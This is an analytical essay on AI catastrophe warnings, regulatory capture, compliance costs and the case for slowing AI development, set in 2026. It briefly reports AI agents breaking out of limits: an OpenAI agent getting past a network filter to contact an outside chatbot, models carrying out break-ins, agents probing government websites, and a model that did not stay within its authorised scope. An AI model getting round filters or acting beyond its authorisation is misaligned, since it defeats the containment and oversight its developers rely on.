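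Suspicions about motives returned in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. The Los Angeles Times article says the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. A critique in Prospect says the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, so that journalists treat its enthusiasts and doomsayers as the experts and everyone else as a sceptic.

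Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the accusations about motives are clearly false. He points out that AI researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that 72 percent of respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted safety research to get more priority. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also thinks frightening the public would be an incredibly stupid way to sell a product.

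This is good evidence that the warnings are mostly sincere, but it doesn't refute Andreessen, whose argument allows for any number of sincere Baptists. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) note in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may also be able to kill us. Motives are also a poor guide because both sides have them. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, venture capitalists such as Andreessen stand to gain the most from limiting the conversation about AI. He repeated the bootlegger argument in July 2023 on a podcast that his own firm sponsored (Fortune, 2023).

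### What the companies lobbied for

A better test of capture is what companies did when governments proposed rules. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that powerful models should need a licence. He also said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). A licence is the kind of rule Andreessen fears, since a large company can afford the lawyers and a start-up may not. But *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act.

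California's SB 1047 was the most important test. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, pay for outside audits and face lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes and then said it would probably do more good than harm.

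A simple theory of regulatory capture would have predicted that the largest companies would support the bill and small ones would oppose it, the opposite of what happened. After the veto, the heads of Microsoft and a16z published a joint plea against burdensome regulation, and *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences* (2024) mocks them for presenting it as a defence of small companies. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

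Makers of open models had a more specific reason to worry about SB 1047. A company that publishes a model can't control what others do with it, and may hesitate to publish if a court could hold the company responsible. Legislators amended the bill so that developers would have to shut down only the copies they still controlled, but developers still feared lawsuits. The best-known company affected was Meta, a large, established firm.

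Anthropic may also support regulation out of self-interest. A company that already writes safety plans has little extra work to do if the law requires them, while a rival that doesn't must hire people to write them. Anthropic could gain this advantage even if it supports the rules for good reasons. So far the advantage is small, because the laws that passed exempt small companies from most of their duties and the other large companies had already promised to publish similar plans.

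A clearer case of incumbents gaining from fear comes from another part of AI policy, where people's fears had nothing to do with extinction. In early 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reversed her position on driverless vehicles. City Journal notes that a drivers' group supported by Uber cheered the decision.

### How much law the alarm produced

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues wrote the fullest version of the panic argument, for the Abundance Institute, which promotes technological progress. They define a *technopanic* as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium. They accept that AI can do real harm, and that many critics discuss it calmly. They object to rhetoric that compares AI to gods or the Terminator and then calls for extreme measures. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

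Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that journalists spread fear of AI because it attracts readers. A *Guardian* editor said that an article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Politicians then come under pressure to act on the most prominent danger. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, one senator suggested starting from the assumption that AI wants to kill us. The State Department spent $250,000 on a report that recommended outlawing models above a certain level of computing power. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues compare such reactions to the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War and the surveillance laws that followed the attacks of September 2001.

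Their main evidence about legislation is a count of bills. By the middle of 2023, state legislators had introduced more than 90 bills on AI, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. But this count includes bills on deepfakes, hiring software and government use of algorithms, which legislators could well have proposed even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Most bills also fail, and the number of laws that deal with catastrophe is far smaller.

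| Measure | Who must comply | What it requires on catastrophic risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits, liability | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
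| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medicine | Nothing specific | EU postponed it to December 2027 and August 2028 |
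| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He was objecting to the cost threshold that protected start-ups. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53, which followed their report, became law a year after the veto. It doesn't require audits or a built-in means of shutdown, and it creates no new liability for disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen.

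SB 53 is therefore partly a response to the warnings, but it does not seem a panicked one. New York's legislators passed a stricter bill in 2025, and Governor Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's before she signed it.

In Washington, opponents of regulation have had more influence than the people who warn of catastrophe. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. That summer Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal 99 to 1. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The alarm of September 2026 was the loudest so far, and its immediate result was the White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*), which nobody can enforce in court.

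The suspicion that companies want to shape the rules fits this outcome better than the theory of panic does. The companies warned the public of great danger and ended up with promises they could largely interpret themselves. But Trump had rejected binding rules more firmly than the companies had. A new Congress may also behave differently, and the Sanders bill shows that some legislators would go much further.

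### What compliance costs

Europe's expensive AI rules mostly address present harms. The European Commission proposed its requirements for high-risk AI in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They cover uses such as sorting job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the supplier of a typical €170,000 system would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance checked, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's price.

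The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, published a much larger estimate of €31 billion over five years for the European economy, and up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had applied the extra cost to all spending on AI, though only a minority of systems would count as high-risk. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality-control system, which many firms already have. Both estimates are projections, since companies have not yet had to comply.

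According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the postponement came with new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The EU kept the duties for the most powerful general models. European officials said they delayed the other rules mainly because technical standards weren't ready and companies were complaining about the burden, although a critic might call this crowding out, because rules against discrimination have to wait while rules against catastrophe apply.

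There seems to be no careful public estimate of what SB 53 costs. If a company hired 20 people at $400,000 a year each to write the plans and reports, which is probably an overestimate, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold and 0.04 percent for one earning $20 billion. Fines are at most $1 million per violation. Costs of this size would not noticeably delay a medicine. Licensing frontier models or halting their training would cost far more, and experience with SB 53 is little help in judging those proposals.

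### Advertising the danger

In his March 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that the warnings backfired because people who said superhuman AI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity. Investors made the companies rich, and the White House came to see language models as vital to the nation. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human supervision, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to a more compliant Altman. Marcus suspects that hype was part of why Hegseth was so aggressive. He also fears that nobody will listen to warnings when the danger is real.

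Other critics describe a similar effect. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that claims of imminent human-level AI are central to companies' pitch to investors. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it".

The best evidence that warnings of AI catastrophe backfired comes from before the public warnings of 2023. Altman wrote in February of that year that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. So fear of AI catastrophe probably helped to create three of the leading AI companies. Alexander's point that company leaders held these fears before they had companies suggests that they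 were sincere, but it also supports Marcus's argument.

It is less clear that later warnings sped up AI development. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and two months before the pause letter. Investors could see that millions of people were using the product, so they didn't need extinction warnings to persuade them. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so somebody would probably have built such models anyway. Since the summer of 2026, fear of extinction has also led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training.

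Marcus's argument depends on the claim that the warners oversold AI. He supports it with a list of weaknesses he drew up in mid-2025, including poor planning and an inability to work without human help, but models have improved a great deal since then. If AI is as powerful as the warners say, governments would have noticed eventually. The warnings could have made them notice sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

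### Two restrictions whose effects researchers measured

Because laws on catastrophic risk are so new, people who fear overreaction often cite two earlier European restrictions that were about privacy, not extinction.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose sharply in Italy, which probably explains part of the recovery.

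People still quote the 50 percent, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on bad suggestions from ChatGPT. A ban on the much better tools of 2026 would probably do more damage, and the four-week ban can't show what a permanent one would do.

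The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more informative because it took effect, in May 2018, and lasted. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half.

Losing those apps matters even though many had few users, because developers can't tell in advance which apps people will like. If one new app in 1,000 becomes a hit, a fall from 100,000 new apps to 50,000 means 50 fewer hits. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third. They didn't put a value on the extra privacy. They also had no good comparison group, because the law applied to nearly every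 app with European users, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, while SB 53 applies to a few very large companies. The study therefore gives reason to be wary of broad AI rules, such as a licence for every new model or liability for everyone who publishes one. It is much weaker evidence against rules that apply only to frontier developers.

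In another study of the GDPR, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg looked at the outside companies that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of them for European visitors, and they tended to keep the largest. Market concentration rose by 17 percent on a standard measure, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising. American technology companies had lobbied hard against the law. So opposition to SB 1047 from OpenAI, Google and Meta is good evidence that they didn't want it, but it doesn't prove that they would have lost ground to smaller rivals if Newsom had signed it.

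## Whether slowing down would reduce the danger

The laws that followed the extinction warnings have barely slowed frontier AI, so we can't tell from them whether a real slowdown would make anyone safer. In the inequality *p × e × H > C*, e is the share of the danger that a response would remove. It could well be negative, meaning that a slowdown would make catastrophe more likely. In that case, the expected harm from slowing down would rise with p, so the people with the highest p(doom) would have the most reason to oppose it.

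A slowdown is worth considering only if people remove more danger in the extra time than the slowdown itself adds. Suppose a careful developer is sure to build superintelligence first if it doesn't wait, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If it waits a year to do safety research, a careless rival might build superintelligence first, with a 20 percent risk.

| Careful developer's risk after a year of safety research | Waiting backfires if the rival's chance of being first exceeds |
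|---|---|
| 9.5% | 5% |
| 8% | 17% |
| 5% | 33% |

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a pause. For example, someone who thinks safety research is slow should worry about even a small chance that a pause would let a careless rival take the lead.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind: running the company more carefully, aligning models with human values, learning what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

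Nora Belrose, who then led research on the inner workings of AI models at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued against a pause in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She said that safety researchers make progress by testing their ideas on real models and seeing what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models, and she expected their work to suffer.

Amodei now says much the same about 2023, so he and Belrose disagree less than it seems. By 2026, researchers had far better models to study. Belrose's objection is still strong against a halt of many years, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from the existing models. It is much weaker against a delay of a few months by a company that has a new model to examine. Bostrom's case for a short, late pause depends on the same point.

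None of this shows how much a month of research improves safety. Gan regards Amodei's argument as a reason for optimism, but points out that a regulator can't base a rule on it without that number.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Some are fairly ordinary, such as causing a recession or creating rules that make safety staff spend their time on paperwork. He accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by persuading governments to fund more safety research.

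One of the most serious risks of slowing down is that the work would continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, AI development could shift from companies to armed forces, which Bostrom expects would lead to more destructive uses and less public oversight. City Journal argued in 2023 that AI progress would not stop worldwide, so the main safety question was whether America or its rivals would make those advances first.

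Katja Grace answered this kind of argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by pointing out that countries often hold back from valuable technologies, sometimes without any agreement to do so. Hardly anyone is trying to create genetically modified people, for example, although it might give a country an advantage. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a country would wait decades to benefit from modified children, while a company can sell a better model within weeks.

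Grace also doubts that AI development is like an ordinary arms race. A country that builds a powerful weapon first can usually control it. If the winner of an AI race would probably lose control of its AI, winning would have little point, and each side would have a selfish reason to slow down. But this argument depends on what the rivals believe, and a government that puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent may well think the race is worth winning.

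The objection also assumes that the rival would be more careless. If Chinese developers took as much care as American ones, losing the race would give Americans good reasons to worry about Chinese power, but it would not make AI catastrophe more likely.

### Overhang

If developers had to pause training larger models, chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime. This would build up unused potential, called an *overhang*, and AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

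Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. Without a pause, developers might train a model with twice today's computing power after six months and one with four times after a year, learning something from the smaller model before building the larger one. After a year's pause, they could go straight to the larger one, and better algorithms would make the jump even bigger. Belrose feared that a jump like this could give immense power to one or a few AIs. Bostrom adds that society would have had less practice living with weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on home computers, after which nobody could control them.

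An overhang would cancel part of the delay, but AI would probably be no further ahead after the pause than without one. The added danger comes from the size of the jump, which a regulator could limit, for instance by letting developers double the size of their largest training run only once every six months after the pause. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and they could use some of the extra computing power for safety research, as in Gan's plan. Algorithms are harder to limit, because a researcher can improve one without a large data centre.

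City Journal used "overhang" differently, to mean the abilities of existing models that nobody had yet put to use. It argued, correctly, that a pause could not prevent the disruption those models would cause. A pause in training therefore can't remove all the danger, because people can still give an old model new tools or run thousands of copies of it together.

### Enforcement and power

For a pause to last, somebody has to check that everyone is complying. Bostrom worries that the organisation built to do this could push the world towards totalitarianism. Countries might also cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict.

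The power inspectors would need depends on what they have to find. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is much easier to find than a small laboratory. Bostrom describes a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle. That would be closer to arms control than to watching everyone who owns a computer. But as algorithms improved, developers could use smaller data centres, and inspectors would need to search more places. A long pause would therefore need more intrusive enforcement than a short one.

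Going ahead could also concentrate power, because a company or government that alone controlled a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any inspector.

### Pausing too early, or for too long

If developers pause before they have anything useful to do with the time, people may decide that pauses are pointless and refuse one later, when it would help. Bostrom thinks a call for a pause can do similar damage if companies ignore it and no catastrophe follows, because people then stop believing the warnings.

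That is roughly what happened after the 2023 pause letter. Yet in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slower progress, so the failed call hadn't made a later one impossible. Without the letter, they might have endorsed slower progress sooner, or they might never have taken the idea seriously. One case isn't enough to tell which, especially since the break-in at Hugging Face had changed many people's minds in between.

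A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water, but not just yet, and who thinks the same a minute later. A government might likewise postpone a launch every time the date arrived. Leaders will also usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group of them will have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to break this cycle in most cases, so the risk of a permanent pause is greatest if a single body controls the timing for the whole world. If the pause had an end date, leaders would have to decide to prolong it.

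### Three kinds of pause

Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. A worldwide pause keeps the work from moving elsewhere, but it also leaves nobody outside the pause to break it if it lasts too long. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up some of its lead | A rival catches up | It needs no new authority | It is short if the lead is short |
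| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | It also binds careless companies in that country | Work may move abroad or to the military |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The countries agree to resume | Rivals who comply gain nothing | Countries may cheat, or the ban may become permanent |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it is unlikely to last too long or to create a powerful new authority. If the case for caution is very clear, a rival that catches up may agree to stop as well. But when he wrote the paper, it was unclear which company was ahead, and any lead was only a few months.

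He thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials introduce it for technical reasons than if a popular movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A rule that allows development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a moratorium, but it would be hard to write standards precise enough to use.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September proposal uses parts of all three approaches. Its first step is for every frontier company to host outside evaluators permanently, as some banks do with their supervisors. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees. They could publish their conclusions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unflattering findings.

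The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. American antitrust law normally prohibits such agreements between competitors, so the government would have to grant an exemption. The third step is for democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares such an agreement to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and thinks it is barely possible.

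Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae points out that this lets outsiders check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. Evaluators could still make a later slowdown work, since a company is more likely to hold back if it can verify that its rivals are doing the same.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman also promised to bring in evaluators. Musk said Amodei was right, but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That is a much weaker measure, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

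According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Trump refused, and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

Another objection is that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leader benefits if everyone has to stay in their current position. This is a good reason for a public body to set the limits, and by November Amodei was asking for a law.

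The law he outlined would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. It would also make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

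Researchers could go on using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra progress the new model would have brought. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait would set them back about a day and a half, and a 90-day wait about nine days. If it would double the speed of research, the losses would be 14 and 90 days. The rule would therefore have little effect until each new model greatly sped up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears.

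Mowshowitz supports several of these ideas but doubts that companies will follow their spirit. He says evaluators are not getting the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that reason would not apply if those states paused too. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply.

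### How much of a lead there is to spend

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei accepts that this would be bad. The Indian Express reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, protect American models from theft, and restrict *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. The AI Futures Project, which Gan cites, puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months. Both estimates are far short of the two-year lead Amodei once hoped for. In a February 2025 interview described in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he said he wanted to use export controls to keep that lead and spend part of it on safety.

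How quickly a slowdown would use up the American lead over China depends partly on how research speed responds to computing power. Gan assumes that a company needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. By that rule, a company that gave up half of its research computing would lose only about 30 percent of its speed. If American companies did this for a year, they would make about eight and a half months' worth of progress. If China kept up its present pace, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to three. If American companies stopped research completely, the lead would be gone in six and a half months.

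However, China might not keep up its present pace. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and copy, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up with a leader that had stopped would take about a year.

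ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies waited longer to release finished models, the lead might even grow, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But this would delay only the releases, and American companies could keep improving their models internally at full speed.

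These figures are informed estimates, and the theft of one model could erase much of the lead. American companies may have a more lasting advantage in chips. Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

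The evidence therefore suggests that the United States could slow down alone for a few months, or slow partially for about a year, and probably stay ahead. It could not expect to stay ahead if it stopped alone for several years. Opponents of a long American pause are right about that, but their argument doesn't apply to an agreement that China joins and keeps. No such agreement exists yet. In September, the two governments announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is useful, but it doesn't slow AI development.

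### What happened when companies paused

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes its pause in August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause at Anthropic. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) covers a wider pause at OpenAI in September. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports Anthropic's latest delay.

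| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Use of the time | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Stronger internal controls | Little; GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks, August | Followed break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | Security and alignment work | Little; it released new models on 1 and 22 September |
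| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, September | An agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Adding safeguards | Hard to separate from the shelved release |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved | Not clear | A major release |
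| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model, November | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Moved staff and fixed over 18,000 security issues | A later model |

Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, while Press Trust of India attributed it to the escape past the filter.

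None of the pauses obviously harmed revenue. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from the more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. The higher figure comes from unnamed sources, and customers were mostly paying for existing models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. Its shares rose about 10 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay.

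Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons not to read much into the share price. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, and investors may already have known about the delay. In October Anthropic had told them it was postponing the training by more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue.

The clearest loss came from an earlier decision to hold back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but it illustrates how a company can lose part of its lead without immediately losing sales.

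Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the latest delay, because only the company knows when it had meant to start training. The author still believes there was some delay, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could verify the delay if they saw the original schedule and were free to publish it. The delay is also only partial. UA.News notes that smaller experiments have continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

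There is less evidence that the pauses made AI safer. Fixing 18,000 security issues should make Anthropic's models harder to steal, but the number doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. At OpenAI, an agent got past a filter on 20 September, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run. So the August pause had not solved the problem of containing agents, although the new incident seems to have been far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

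### From six weeks to several years

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that some companies can stop briefly without serious harm to themselves, but much weaker evidence about a long pause that a government imposes on everyone.

Most of the ways a pause can backfire take time. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 17 percent in six weeks, which is too little to cause a dangerous jump, but sixteenfold in two years. Six weeks is also much shorter than every estimate here of the American lead over China, so these pauses couldn't show what happens when the lead runs out.

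The pauses of 2026 were also voluntary, so the companies could pick a convenient moment, carry on with smaller experiments, and keep selling the models they had. A law would have to bind companies that didn't want to stop, and some of them might move abroad, hide their work or fight the law in court. No inspector had to enforce the 2026 pauses, so they couldn't show whether enforcement would work or whether it would give the enforcers too much power.

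The results of short pauses could overstate or understate what longer ones would achieve. Companies probably fix the easiest problems in the first few weeks, so later months might achieve less. But nobody could learn how an advanced model works internally in six weeks, and a longer pause might allow progress on problems like this.

In January 2027 Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin training. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't. If Anthropic extends the delay while a competitor moves ahead, outsiders will learn much more about what a company loses by pausing than they could from the previous six weeks.
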